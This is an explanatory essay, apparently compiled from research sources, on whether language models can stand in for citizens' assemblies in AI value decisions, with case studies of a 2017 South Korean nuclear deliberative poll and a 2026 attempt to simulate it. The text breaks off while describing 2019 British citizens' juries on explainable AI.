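# Limits of citizens' assembly proxies for technical and high-volume AI decisions

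## The proposal: let a model predict what a citizens' assembly would decide

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it over weeks or months and then make recommendations. It is one type of what political scientists call mini-publics. Public authorities use them for urban planning, health services, environmental policy and other matters where any decision leaves somebody worse off.

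*A proposal for importing society's values* (Jan Leike, 2023) suggests that developers record people deliberating, train a language model on the recordings, and use the model to predict what a mini-public would decide on questions none has discussed. The prediction could determine how a chatbot answers a question about abortion, or serve more generally as a standard for judging what an AI system does. But AI systems face many decisions that are poorly suited to a panel of citizens, because they require deep expertise, arise by the million, or must be made within hours.

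### Mini-publics and what they cost

A citizens' assembly has roughly 50 to 200 members and ends in agreed recommendations. A citizens' jury is smaller, usually 12 to 25 people who meet for a few days on one question. The political scientist James Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, and participants need not agree. Deliberative polls usually have around 500 participants, according to Democracy Journal. In all these formats, the organisers give members a briefing, which consists of evidence, expert testimony and framing, and the members produce a verdict, which may be a vote share, a ranking or a set of recommendations.

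The best-documented figures on cost and length come from a 2020 OECD report, which collected 289 such processes held between 1986 and October 2019. *Key trends*, a chapter of that report by Česnulaitytė, gives an average cost of €1,822,775 for a citizens' assembly and €66,579 for a citizens' jury or panel. The OECD's jury category is broad, and its groups average 34 members. The assembly figure deserves some caution because the collection contains only six assemblies, and the report gives no cost for deliberative polls. All of these figures predate the inflation of the early 2020s.

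Mini-publics are slow as well. In another chapter of the OECD report, Claudia Chwalisz found that they met for an average of 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks, and juries for an average of 4.1 days over five weeks. Among the cases with a known preparation time, about half needed twelve weeks or more before the first meeting, and almost all needed at least five. A jury with twelve weeks of preparation therefore delivers its verdict about four months after work begins.

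Deliberative democrats have a reason to predict deliberation rather than opinion, even though an opinion poll would be far quicker. They believe a law gets its authority from an exchange of reasons among equals, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore explains in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*. An AI system that described citizens' current preferences in great detail would improve on polling, but it would leave out that exchange. Landemore sees such a description as at most a starting point for deliberation.

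### Leike's reasons

Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. He published the proposal on 9 March 2023 on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and said that it did not necessarily represent his employer's plans. He distinguishes making an AI system follow its user's wishes from deciding what a whole society should allow people to use AI for and how a system should behave by default. Technology companies were mostly making the societal decisions unilaterally. OpenAI's staff wrote the content policy for its models and often disagreed about the details. Leike feared that, without a better process, these questions would be settled according to commercial incentives.

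Leike's examples range from small matters, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke, to which scientific research to pursue and which drugs are safe enough to approve. He accepts that some of these decisions take considerable expertise, but he thinks they are still partly questions of value because reasonable people with the same information would disagree about them.

Leike proposes simulating mini-publics because convening real ones does not scale. A democratic process could write a constitution for an AI system, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written list of principles, but it could not judge every training example that has to be labeled under that constitution. He puts the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also wants provisional answers to new questions within minutes,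 while a real panel takes weeks or months.

If a panel costs 300,000 dollars, to take an illustrative figure, putting a million questions to panels would cost 300 billion dollars. At the OECD's average costs, it would cost about 67 billion euros with juries and 1.8 trillion euros with assemblies. Leike calculated that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage, so one dollar would buy a deliberation that takes people tens of hours. A million questions would then cost a million dollars. He warns that hard questions would need much more computation. Even at 1,000 dollars a question, the simulations would cost a billion dollars, one three-hundredth of the cost of real panels.

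### How the simulation would work

First, hired workers collect questions by going through chatbot conversations and marking those that depend on values: politically or culturally sensitive topics, grey areas in the content policy, and default behaviour that people might object to. They leave out mathematics, closed tasks and factual questions, which usually require reasoning rather than a choice between values.

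The developers then record people deliberating. The participants come from varied backgrounds, and each writes a page or two about their upbringing, political leanings, firm moral views and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to demographic labels because people with the same age, sex and income often disagree. An AI assistant drafts a neutral overview of the subject and answers factual questions, and another AI system may act as facilitator. AI is meant to do as much as possible of the gathering and digesting of information, leaving the value judgements to people. The participants discuss the question, look for a compromise and explain their decisions.

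In the third step, the developers fine-tune a language model on these records by imitation learning. The model receives a participant's background text and learns to produce what that participant said and decided. A developer can then give it a different background text to make it imitate a different person.

To answer a new question, the developer runs many copies of the model with different backgrounds, generates a discussion between them and reduces the outcome to a single answer. Leike leaves the method of reduction open. The discussion could run until it yields a compromise. The simulated participants could also vote, perhaps by ranking options, though majority voting tends to override a minority with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which each voter has a budget of credits and uses the square of the number of votes cast, so one vote takes one credit, two take four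 and three take nine. A minority can then put many of its credits toward the few issues it cares most about. Real voters might secretly trade votes under such a system, but a developer can prevent this in a simulation. Leike would also rerun each discussion with a different mix of backgrounds to see whether the answer changes.

He imagines a button next to each ChatGPT reply that lets the user object to it. Pressing it starts a simulated mini-public on whether the reply was appropriate. The user can read the whole discussion and take part in it. If the outcome goes against ChatGPT, the case can go to human reviewers and from there into training, or the user can keep the matter private and discard the result.

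Leike considers three ways to measure success:

- The usual training measure, validation loss, shows how well the model predicts text it has not seen. He finds it of little use here, since it rewards getting individual phrases right when what matters is the general drift of someone's values.
- The people who took part can score how well the model represents them.
- Developers can compare the simulated verdict with the verdict of a real mini-public on the same question.

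The comparison with a real mini-public comes closest to what he cares about. It is also the most expensive, because it needs a real panel each time, and the simulation was built to avoid that expense. He still wants real people to check a share of the results permanently, so that the model does not drift. For the same reason, the simulated backgrounds should belong to real people who could be convened.

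### The drawbacks Leike concedes

He lists many drawbacks, and several bear on whether a predicted verdict can replace a real one. Most people never take part, and the few whose deliberations go into the training data have a large influence on the model's later predictions. The procedure relies on technology that most people do not understand, which weakens its legitimacy. A bad rule for combining opinions can spoil the result. When a decision turns out badly, anyone can read the discussion to see where it went wrong, but there is nobody to hold responsible.

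Leike also concedes that the model's predictions may be inaccurate. Language models carry stereotypes from their training text, and they may perform worse on rare views and on questions unlike those in the training data. Deliberation matters because people learn and change their minds, and in 2023 Leike thought this was technically hard to reproduce in a model. He warns against relying too heavily on a simulated process for important decisions.

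He also grants that a democratic process can give a foolish result, and mentions Boaty McBoatface, which won a 2016 online vote to name a British polar research ship. The voters in that poll were self-selected, and nobody briefed them or asked them to discuss anything, so it is weak evidence about an assembly whose members are chosen by lot and study the question.

### A claim that somebody can check

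Leike's model imitates people. The idea becomes more attractive if developers instead train a system only to predict. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build such a system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe its two parts, a generator that produces hypotheses and explanations and an estimator that assigns probabilities to statements. The estimator is meant to have no preference about how the world turns out.

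The model's training data is rewritten so that each claim carries its source. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true claim that Ptolemy wrote it. The model can then use false or biased text as evidence about the people who produced it, without adopting what they said. During training, the model also gets no feedback on how its predictions affect the world, so it cannot learn to skew them towards a preferred outcome.

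A system of this kind has difficulty with values because no observation settles whether a chatbot ought to refuse a certain request. But "Fifty citizens drawn by lot, given this briefing, would vote for refusal" is a claim about what people would do, and someone who doubts it can bring fifty citizens together and count the votes. Developers can therefore train a model to predict the verdict of a real mini-public and check the prediction against that verdict. One use that Fornasiere and colleagues have in mind is a guardrail that checks an AI agent's next step against the question "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" Some harms are plain, but in doubtful cases somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and a predicted verdict is one possible way to decide.

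That is an inference from their design. LawZero's overview does not propose citizens' assemblies as a prediction target, and parts of it fit poorly with the idea. To prevent misuse, the public version of the Scientist AI would refuse questions about how agents behave, and that ban may well cover a question about how a panel would vote. Another difficulty is what Fornasiere and colleagues call performative prediction, in which a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. If the members of a validation panel, a real mini-public convened to check a predicted verdict, have already read the prediction, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the prediction was accurate. In training, LawZero's remedy is to ask the estimator how likely an event would be if it had given a particular answer, but its researchers say that getting accurate replies to such questions remains an open problem. For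 a validation panel, a simpler precaution is to keep the prediction sealed until the members have voted.

A prediction of what an assembly would decide can be checked, unlike the more ambitious target in Leike's subtitle, "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the term as Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an extremely advanced AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and understood themselves perfectly, so far as most of them would then agree. This can't be checked because no one can assemble those people and ask them. Leike instead proposes imitating the people of today and recording new deliberations when their views change, and he acknowledges that moral progress under this scheme would be no faster than people's own.

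The proposal also assumes that there is one answer to what a mini-public would decide. Landemore points out that nobody has tested this, and known assemblies have been single events. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues that the same group would reach a different result if another person spoke first. The closest thing to a test that Landemore can find is the French Great National Debate of 2019, in which eighteen regional assemblies met under similar conditions within about two weeks. Twelve of them arrived at the same specific idea, a new form of democratic governance for the green transition. That is encouraging, although the other six did not, and each assembly drew its members from a different region.

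How much this matters depends on the question. If nine panels in ten would vote yes and the tenth would vote no, even the best possible forecast will look wrong one time in ten. A predictor should therefore report a probability rather than a verdict. A single validation panel can't confirm or refute that probability, so checking it requires several panels on the same question or a record over many questions. Both make checking more expensive.

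### Expertise, volume and speed

The expertise limit concerns questions that people cannot judge well without long training. Most mini-publics have dealt with other kinds of questions. Česnulaitytė counts 43 processes on urban planning and 32 on health, and observes that the most common subjects are ones where citizens can easily contribute their own opinions and experience. Technology is a more frequent subject at national level, but mini-publics on it peaked between 1995 and 2005 and have declined since. Leike's first step helps by screening out purely factual questions, but the decision to approve a drug would pass the screen because it involves both facts and values. One way around this is to give citizens only part of the work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly separates stating what a society values and which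 risks it will accept from the other tasks called AI governance, and holds that assemblies suit some of these tasks better than others.

The OECD's collection of deliberative processes grew by an average of 25 a year between 2016 and 2019. At that pace, a million verdicts would take 40,000 years. There are easier ways to apply people's judgements to many decisions. One food charity's project, for example, trained a model of each stakeholder and let the models vote. The results of such methods still need to be checked against something.

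Real mini-publics are too slow for emergencies. Five weeks is close to the minimum preparation time, and a company whose AI system is doing damage has only hours. *Democratising AI alignment challenges and proposals*, another essay from the same forum, suggests that companies keep limited emergency powers within values agreed beforehand, and that an independent board review their use afterwards. The public would have a say before and after the emergency but not during it.

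### Three ways for a predicted verdict to fail

A predicted verdict can let its users down in three distinct ways, and the remedies differ.

A prediction may have no real verdict to check it against, and at high volume this is normal. Suppose a developer has a million yes-or-no predictions, draws 100 at random and convenes a validation panel on each. At 300,000 dollars a panel, the check costs 30 million dollars. Even if every panel confirms the prediction, the developer cannot rule out 30,000 wrong predictions among the million, because an error rate of 3 per cent would still produce 100 confirmations about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The check would not identify the wrong predictions either. Urgent decisions have a similar problem, because the panel's verdict arrives long after somebody has acted.

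Even when a real verdict exists, it may be a poor standard. The members may have misunderstood the evidence, or the briefing may have left out something important. A perfect prediction would then reproduce the mistake. More data and better models would not fix this problem, which is the one to expect on questions that need expertise.

The model may also mispredict a verdict that was worth having. One can check for this by having it predict the answer to a question that a real mini-public has already decided and comparing the two, as in an attempt to simulate a South Korean deliberation on nuclear power.

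On technical questions, fixing one of these failures can cause another. Leike hopes that simulation will make expertise easier to obtain, since the model has read the technical literature and can use more computation to be a well-informed participant. But people's values tend to change as they become better educated and learn to think more critically, so he calls making simulated people more capable without changing their values a very important long-term problem. If a developer finds that ordinary citizens don't understand a question well enough and simulates better-educated ones instead, this removes the poor standard. It also removes the real verdict to check the prediction against, because the simulated citizens no longer correspond to anyone who could sit on a validation panel.

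### Should a model take part in democratic decisions at all?

Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate predictor. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, examine projects that use language models to represent individuals by predicting how they would judge policy proposals. They conclude that language models should not be used in formal democratic decision-making. Taking part in a decision has value apart from the quality of the result, and a system that predicts what people would have said removes that participation even when its prediction is correct.

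Leike replies that the simulation supplements real panels. He wants people involved in every important decision, through actual mini-publics or other democratic institutions, and offers the model as a much cheaper approximation for questions that would otherwise reach none of them. This answers a good part of the objection. A company's content policy is not a formal democratic decision today, so in practice a simulation would displace a handful of employees, not citizens. The reply is less convincing where a regulator or legislature adopts the predictions, or where a company calls them the public's decision. It also depends on somebody sorting the important questions from the rest, and Leike does not say who should do that.

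Landemore is more open to prediction. She asks whether AI could simulate or predict the outcome of a deliberation that included everybody, and she expects the old conflict between good deliberation and mass participation to return in a milder form. She thinks better decisions might outweigh the loss of legitimacy, up to a point.

Others doubt that even a real mini-public has the authority that a prediction of its decision would rely on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, which together are an incomplete model of democracy. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate, and she looks for other political uses for them. If she is right,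 an accurate prediction would still be useful evidence of what an informed group of citizens is likely to think, but it would not give anyone the right to impose that view on everyone else.

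## A nuclear power decision in South Korea, and an attempt to simulate it

In October 2017, 471 South Koreans voted on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near Busan and Ulsan. They had spent a month considering earthquakes, electricity supply and construction costs, which governments usually leave to engineers and economists. In 2026, researchers simulated the panel with language models and compared the simulated and real panels at each stage. The case is a good test of whether a panel's verdict can be predicted because the organisers surveyed the panel several times and released individual answers to the first survey.

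President Moon Jae-in had promised in his campaign to stop construction of the two reactors. By the time he took office they were 28.8 per cent complete and had cost about 1.4 billion dollars, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. Critics objected to wasted money and lost jobs, and in June the cabinet decided to put the question to a panel of citizens. The government preferred this to a large telephone poll because it wanted thoughtful and informed opinion, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017).

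Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-run operator, stopped work for three months while the panel was prepared and met. It expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won, or 88 million dollars, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That is roughly forty times the OECD's average price for a citizens' assembly, so when a decision holds up an expensive project, the delay can cost far more than the deliberation.

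### Drawing and briefing the panel

The government appointed a nine-member committee to run the process, with a chairman and two members each from the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, survey statistics, and conflict management. *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017), a Korean chronology of the affair, lists them. The committee decided early on that it was running a deliberative poll and not a citizens' jury, although some of the press called it a jury. Its verdict would therefore be the result of a final survey.

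The committee's final report, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017), describes how the panel was drawn. The committee first surveyed 20,006 adults, chosen at random within 160 groups defined by region, sex and age. Of these, 5,981 were willing to take part. The committee then drew 500 of them so that the panel matched the full survey in sex, age and initial opinion on the reactors. On 16 September, 478 people came to the orientation, and 471 stayed to the end.

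Matching the panel on initial opinion removes one obvious source of bias, but the volunteers still differed from respondents as a whole. In the first survey, 45.6 per cent of the panel wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, compared with 39.2 per cent of all respondents. On the same question, 7.5 per cent of the panel had no answer, compared with 16.8 per cent of all respondents.

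The organisers posted each member a 70-page sourcebook on 28 September. The committee wrote the first two chapters, on the procedure and on nuclear power in Korea. The two camps wrote one chapter each, and half the copies had these chapters in the opposite order. Members also had eleven video lectures, one on the procedure and five from each side, and experts from both sides answered questions throughout. According to Participedia, participation in the online lectures was 92 per cent.

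From 13 to 15 October the panel met in Cheonan for four sessions, on general reasons, safety and environment, economics, and a final discussion. In each session, the two sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group then put one question to each side. Many members complained that they had too little time to talk. An hour split among nine people gives each less than seven minutes, and the groups spent part of that hour agreeing on their questions.

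### Disputes over the experts

The two camps argued over who could advise the panel and what those advisers could tell it. The details below come mostly from the side that wanted to resume construction, so they are partisan.

On 20 September, at the halt side's request, the committee asked two ministries to stop government-funded institutes and the plant's operator from working for the resume side. The resume side's delegation (신고리 5,6호기 공론화위원회 건설재개 측 대표단, 2017) protested that the government went on promoting its own plan to abandon nuclear power. Both sides had a point, since many of the people who know reactors best work for organisations that build, run or study them with public money, and the president had already taken a position. The day before the orientation, the halt side also complained of unfairness and threatened to withdraw, according to a statement from the Korean Nuclear Society,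 *신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단 입장* (2017).

The sourcebook caused another dispute when the resume side challenged nineteen items in its opponents' chapter. The Korean Nuclear Society (한국원자력학회, 2017) complained that two were corrected, five received a footnote with the other side's view, and twelve, all of which it considered false, were left unchanged. According to Participedia, a panel of nuclear experts checked every numerical claim in the book, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. The two accounts can't both be quite right about the numbers, but in both, some of the briefing reached the citizens' panel unchecked.

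The resume side gladly accepted the result but still regretted the unverified data and the limits on expert participation. The disputed passages evidently did not prevent it from winning a majority, but they may have changed the size of that majority. A perfect prediction of the vote would also have reproduced any such effect.

### What the panel learned and decided

The committee tested the members' knowledge with eight factual questions taken from the sourcebook. On average they got 2.8 right at the orientation, 4.8 after the reading and lectures, and 6.0 at the end. In the final test, supporters of halting got 76.7 per cent of answers right and supporters of resuming got 73.4 per cent, so ignorance does not explain either vote.

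This learning is real but modest. The questions covered facts such as what fuel reactors use, how many plants Korea has and which country runs the most. None dealt with whether the reactors would survive a strong earthquake or what would happen to electricity prices without them. Even after a month of study, 29 per cent of the members could not give the location of Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A score of six out of eight shows that people read their briefing, but not that they could judge a dispute between two seismologists.

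In the final vote, 59.5 per cent chose to resume construction and 40.5 per cent to halt it, with a sampling margin of error of 3.6 points. Majorities of both men and women favoured resuming, as did every age group except people in their forties. Asked about the longer term, 53.2 per cent of the panel wanted less nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it at its current level and 9.7 per cent wanted more. The committee therefore recommended finishing the two reactors and reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power. It also recommended three measures that panel members had chosen from a list: stricter safety standards, more investment in renewables and a quick solution for spent fuel.

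The recommendation was not binding, but Moon accepted it. On 24 October the cabinet approved both the resumption and a plan for phasing out nuclear power (*신고리 5·6호기 건설 재개 방침과 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 확정*, 2017). Of the citizens who took part, 93.2 per cent said they would respect a result that went against their own view.

### One vote on facts and values

*Why deliberative polling?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily opinion piece written before the panel met, defended consulting the public because the decision raised questions of value, and questioned whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone. That is a good reason to involve citizens, but much of what the panel had to weigh was technical.

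| Part of the question | Largely technical | Largely a matter of values |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | How strong an earthquake the reactors can withstand, and whether a nearby fault is active | How small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, with about 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres |
| Supply | Whether the grid would have enough reserve without the reactors | How much risk of shortage to accept in exchange for less nuclear risk |
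| Cost | What it would cost to finish, to halt, or to build renewables instead | Who should bear the cost, including later generations left with the waste |

The panel gave a single answer to all of this. Someone who voted to halt may have thought the reactors were more dangerous than their designers claimed, or may have accepted the designers' figures and still found the risk too high. An engineer could show that the first voter was mistaken, but not the second, whose objection was about how much risk to accept.

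The surveys help only slightly to tell them apart. Members rated the importance of six considerations on a seven-point scale. Safety averaged 6.6 among those who voted to resume and 6.8 among those who voted to halt. The two groups differed more over the economics of power supply, which averaged 6.4 among the first and 5.4 among the second. These ratings hardly changed between the orientation and the end, even though many members made up their minds in that time. One explanation is that members kept their values and changed their beliefs about what the reactors would do. But nearly all members rated nearly every consideration as important, so the ratings are only a crude measure of what they valued.

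This matters when a verdict is used as a standard. If geologists later established that the nearby fault was active, the 2017 vote would not show what the panel would have decided had it known, because nobody asked the members how their answer depended on whether the fault was active. A model trained on the vote would lack the same information.

### Rebuilding the panel from language models

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce the panel with six language models. For each model, they created 498 agents, copies of the model each instructed to answer as a particular person. They gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. They chose respondents who, as a group, matched the panel in sex, age and initial opinion, but did not tell the agents what their respondents had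 answered.

The agents first chose between resuming and halting. They then read a short summary of each side's case and chose again. Finally, they discussed the choice in 83 groups of six. Each agent spoke three times, in two to four sentences, after reading everything said so far in its group. Between rounds, it answered the same question privately.

The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who took a side. The last column comes from a control condition in which the agents never saw one another's contributions.

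| | Before information | After information | After discussion | Without seeing others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

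Initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the six models, although they were simulating the same people. Support fell in five of the six after they read the summaries, while in the real panel it rose slightly. After the discussion, all six had a majority for halting, the opposite of the real panel's verdict. Their errors ranged from 10 to 29 points, too large to be explained by the real panel's sampling error of 3.6 points.

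Before any information was provided, the agents usually identified which of two groups, such as the old and the young, was more favourable to the reactors. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so in all 21 comparisons where real respondents differed by more than five points. The agents were much worse at estimating how favourable each group was, with average errors of 10 to 32 points depending on the model.

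A simple forecast that took the first survey, dropped the undecided and assumed that nothing would change would have beaten every one of them. It would have predicted 57.0 per cent for resuming, about two points below the final figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since this forecast uses people's initial opinions, which the agents did not have. So Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which they told agents which side their respondents had initially taken, where they had taken one. The final shares came closer to the real panel's but were still 5 to 16 points too low, and they improved mostly because agents adopted whichever side they were given.

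### Discussion without listeners

The control condition in the last column, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, is the most informative part of the experiment. An agent has the same profile, reads the same summaries, speaks the same number of times and answers the same private questions. The only difference is that its record of the discussion contains only its own earlier remarks. If agents change their minds because they hear good arguments from others, they should move much less in this condition.

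The agents that heard nobody moved almost as much as those that heard others. For four of the six models, the final share differed by less than three points between the two conditions, and the largest difference was about nine points. In four of the models, the agents that heard nobody ended closer to the real panel. Most of the change that looks like persuasion in the transcripts therefore happens even when agents hear nobody else.

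The researchers had found the same pattern on questions about Korean environmental and family policy. For five of six models, groups that started evenly split had nearly the same average final split in discussion as in monologue, though agents slightly influenced one another within individual groups. Groups often ended up in a similar place even when the researchers changed the initial mix of opinions, which suggests that each model has a position its agents drift towards.

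A further test gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. Among GPT-6 Sol's agents, 93 per cent changed sides when the argument was presented as their own previous remark, 75 per cent when it had no source, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert, and 18 per cent when it was attributed to a fellow participant. In all six models, a fellow participant's argument moved fewer agents than the same argument with no source, which is a serious defect in a simulation of people learning from one another.

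It is less clear how much the real panel members learned from one another. Between the third and fourth surveys they talked in small groups but also heard presentations and question sessions, and no control group of citizens went through the programme without the discussions. The simulation did have such a control, but its finding that the agents barely respond to each other can't tell us how much the citizens did.

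In principle, a predictor need not work the way people do, as long as it gets the verdict right. But if an agent's final answer reflects the model's own leaning more than the arguments, its accuracy on one question is no reason to trust it on the next, where the public may lean the other way.

### What a steady percentage hides

The real panel's figures of 57.0, 59.3 and 59.2 per cent suggest that a month of study and discussion changed almost nothing. They leave out everyone who had not yet taken a side. The committee's figures for the whole panel are different:

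| | Resume | Halt | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First survey | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| Third survey, after study | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| Fourth survey, after the three-day meeting | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 |

The second survey did not ask this question. More than a third of the panel began undecided, and nearly all of them reached a view. By the last question, which had no undecided option, 19.7 per cent of the panel had moved from undecided to resuming and 16.1 per cent from undecided to halting. Only 7.5 per cent had switched sides. The percentage stayed steady because the undecided split much like those who had already chosen.

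The age groups also moved towards each other. By the committee's figures, among people who took a side in the first survey, about 32 per cent of those in their thirties and 85 per cent of those aged 60 or over supported resuming construction. In the final vote, the figures were 52 and 78 per cent. They are uncertain because each group had only roughly a hundred people or fewer. A simulation could match the overall result and miss this movement.

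When Jang and colleagues allowed agents to reserve judgement, the proportion who did so at the start ranged from 11 to 67 per cent across models. GPT-4.1 mini, at 37 per cent, was close to the real panel's figure. After the discussion, the range was 0 to 27 per cent, against 3.3 per cent in the real panel. Between 13 and 29 per cent of a model's agents would have had to give a different answer to match the real three-way result.

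### Knowing the result and simulating it

When asked directly, without an assigned character, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. But when playing citizens, the same models produced a majority for halting it.

To test whether knowing the real outcome affected the agents, the researchers renamed the plant "Garam units 1 and 2" and removed the date and some place names. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away, one of them by 26 points. Knowledge of the outcome therefore does not explain the failure. It may have helped those three models a little when they saw the real name, although the renaming also changed other details that could have mattered.

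This makes it hard to validate a predictor cheaply on past assemblies. A model asked to forecast the Shin-Kori vote could remember the result, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it can predict the verdict on a question no assembly has considered. A fair test needs verdicts that appeared after the model's training ended or that nobody has published, which means convening new panels or waiting for them.

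### How far the evidence reaches

The experiment is a hard test of one way to simulate a panel, but it is a rather simplified version of the real event, and a fuller simulation might do better. The agents had two summaries of fewer than 350 Korean characters each, while the citizens had a 70-page book and eleven lectures. The agents also had no moderators, and no experts to question. Five facts about a person leave out most of what might shape a view on nuclear power. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the six came from their makers' cheaper ranges.

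Leike's proposal would give the model a page or two about each person and train it on recordings of real deliberations. Jang and colleagues tested whether ready-made models can play citizens convincingly without either step, and their results suggest that the training is necessary.

A broader study points the same way. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of five agents with twelve real citizens' assemblies, using eleven model configurations and 1,980 runs in total. He measured how well people's policy choices fit their reasons. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue and rank several policies, and the measure then takes every pair of participants and asks whether they agree about the policies to the same degree that they agree about the statements:

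Deliberative Reason Index = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations

If the correlation between two people's ratings of the statements is 0.6 and the correlation between their policy rankings is 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and their score is 0.2, out of a perfect score of 1. People can disagree sharply and still score well, provided they disagree about the reasons as much as about the policies. In the human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10 on average. In the model groups, it rose by about 0.03 when the instructions explained how to deliberate well, and the range of uncertainty included zero. The gains were largest on concrete local questions, such as a bridge in Fremantle, while the index fell on contested ones, such as Swiss health care reform.

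The model groups also began with only about a third of the human groups' variety of views, partly because in most groups all five agents were the same model with the same instructions. Flechtner therefore ran a smaller trial with characters built from real assembly members' answers. Variety rose above the human level, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the statements but no more about the policies, whereas in the human assemblies agreement grew more on the policies. Agreement on policies matters most for predicting a verdict, because a verdict is a choice between policies.

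Both studies also found that the conversations looked good. Flechtner's agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of discussion quality, close to the 2.98 for a real European deliberative poll. In the Korean experiments on environmental and family policy, sealed monologues scored at least as well as discussions on justification, respect and concern for the common good. A developer can learn very little from thoughtful transcripts about whether the verdict is right. Flechtner's index, which measures how coherent a group's views are, does not settle that either, because a model could score poorly on it and still predict the winning option.

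### Forecasting a verdict directly

Neither study had a model directly forecast what a panel would decide. Role-play works only if hundreds of agents correctly represent hundreds of people, or if their errors cancel out. A forecaster could instead read the sourcebook, the first survey and the results of similar polls elsewhere, and then give a probability for each possible vote share. This is closer to the honest predictor that LawZero has in mind, and the agents' failure is not evidence against it.

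Such a forecaster would need to predict more than a two-way choice. Any test limited to whether construction should resume would miss the panel's recommendation to finish the reactors but reduce nuclear power. It would also miss the comments that members wrote in their own words. In these, 74 members asked for action against corruption in the nuclear industry and more openness in how it is run, and 59 wanted protection or compensation for people living near the plants. Most simulations would miss such comments too. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that only 11 of 53 studies that used language models to simulate people included any free-text answers.

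It would also have to predict the final share more accurately than the first survey, which came within three points on Shin-Kori. The first survey will sometimes be easier to beat. Matsui (2020), which compares Japan and South Korea, describes a Japanese deliberative poll in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, that greatly increased support for abolishing nuclear power. A forecast of no change would have failed there, and so would a forecast that opinion would move in the same direction as in Korea. Japan would be the better test, but the models' training data probably includes accounts of that poll as well.

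## British citizens' juries on accurate versus explainable AI

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers took for granted that explanation reduces accuracy, which many computer scientists believe and others dispute. The Korean panel, by contrast, heard two camps dispute the facts about nuclear power.

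A patient safety research centre in Manchester, funded by the National Institute for Health Research, commissioned the juries with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO was writing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the votes.

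### Two juries with one programme

One jury met in Coventry and the other in Manchester a week later, each with 18 members and lasting five days. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, helped design the process and supplied the same two facilitators for both. Both juries had the same materials and heard the same presentations.

The organisers advertised for jurors and chose 36 of the 451 applicants to roughly match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The Jefferson Center describes this as random selection, but it did not work like a lottery. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses. Thirty-two of the 36 came through a job website, which may matter because one of the scenarios was about software that screens job applicants.

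On the first two days, the statistician Sofia Olhede spoke about balancing AI and explainability, and a lawyer explained data protection law. The computer scientist Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and the robot ethics professor Alan Winfield argued for explanations. Three outsiders with relevant knowledge had checked all the materials for bias towards either side.

The jurors spent the next two days on four scenarios:

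- **Stroke.** A system uses brain scans, symptoms and medical history to diagnose a stroke and judge its type and severity. Specialists are not always on hand, and the emergency doctors who stand in for them are less accurate.
- **Kidney transplants.** A system sorts waiting patients by their risk of rejecting a kidney, and only those at low risk get priority.
- **Recruitment.** A system chooses which applicants to interview by predicting who would perform well, based on a company's existing data.
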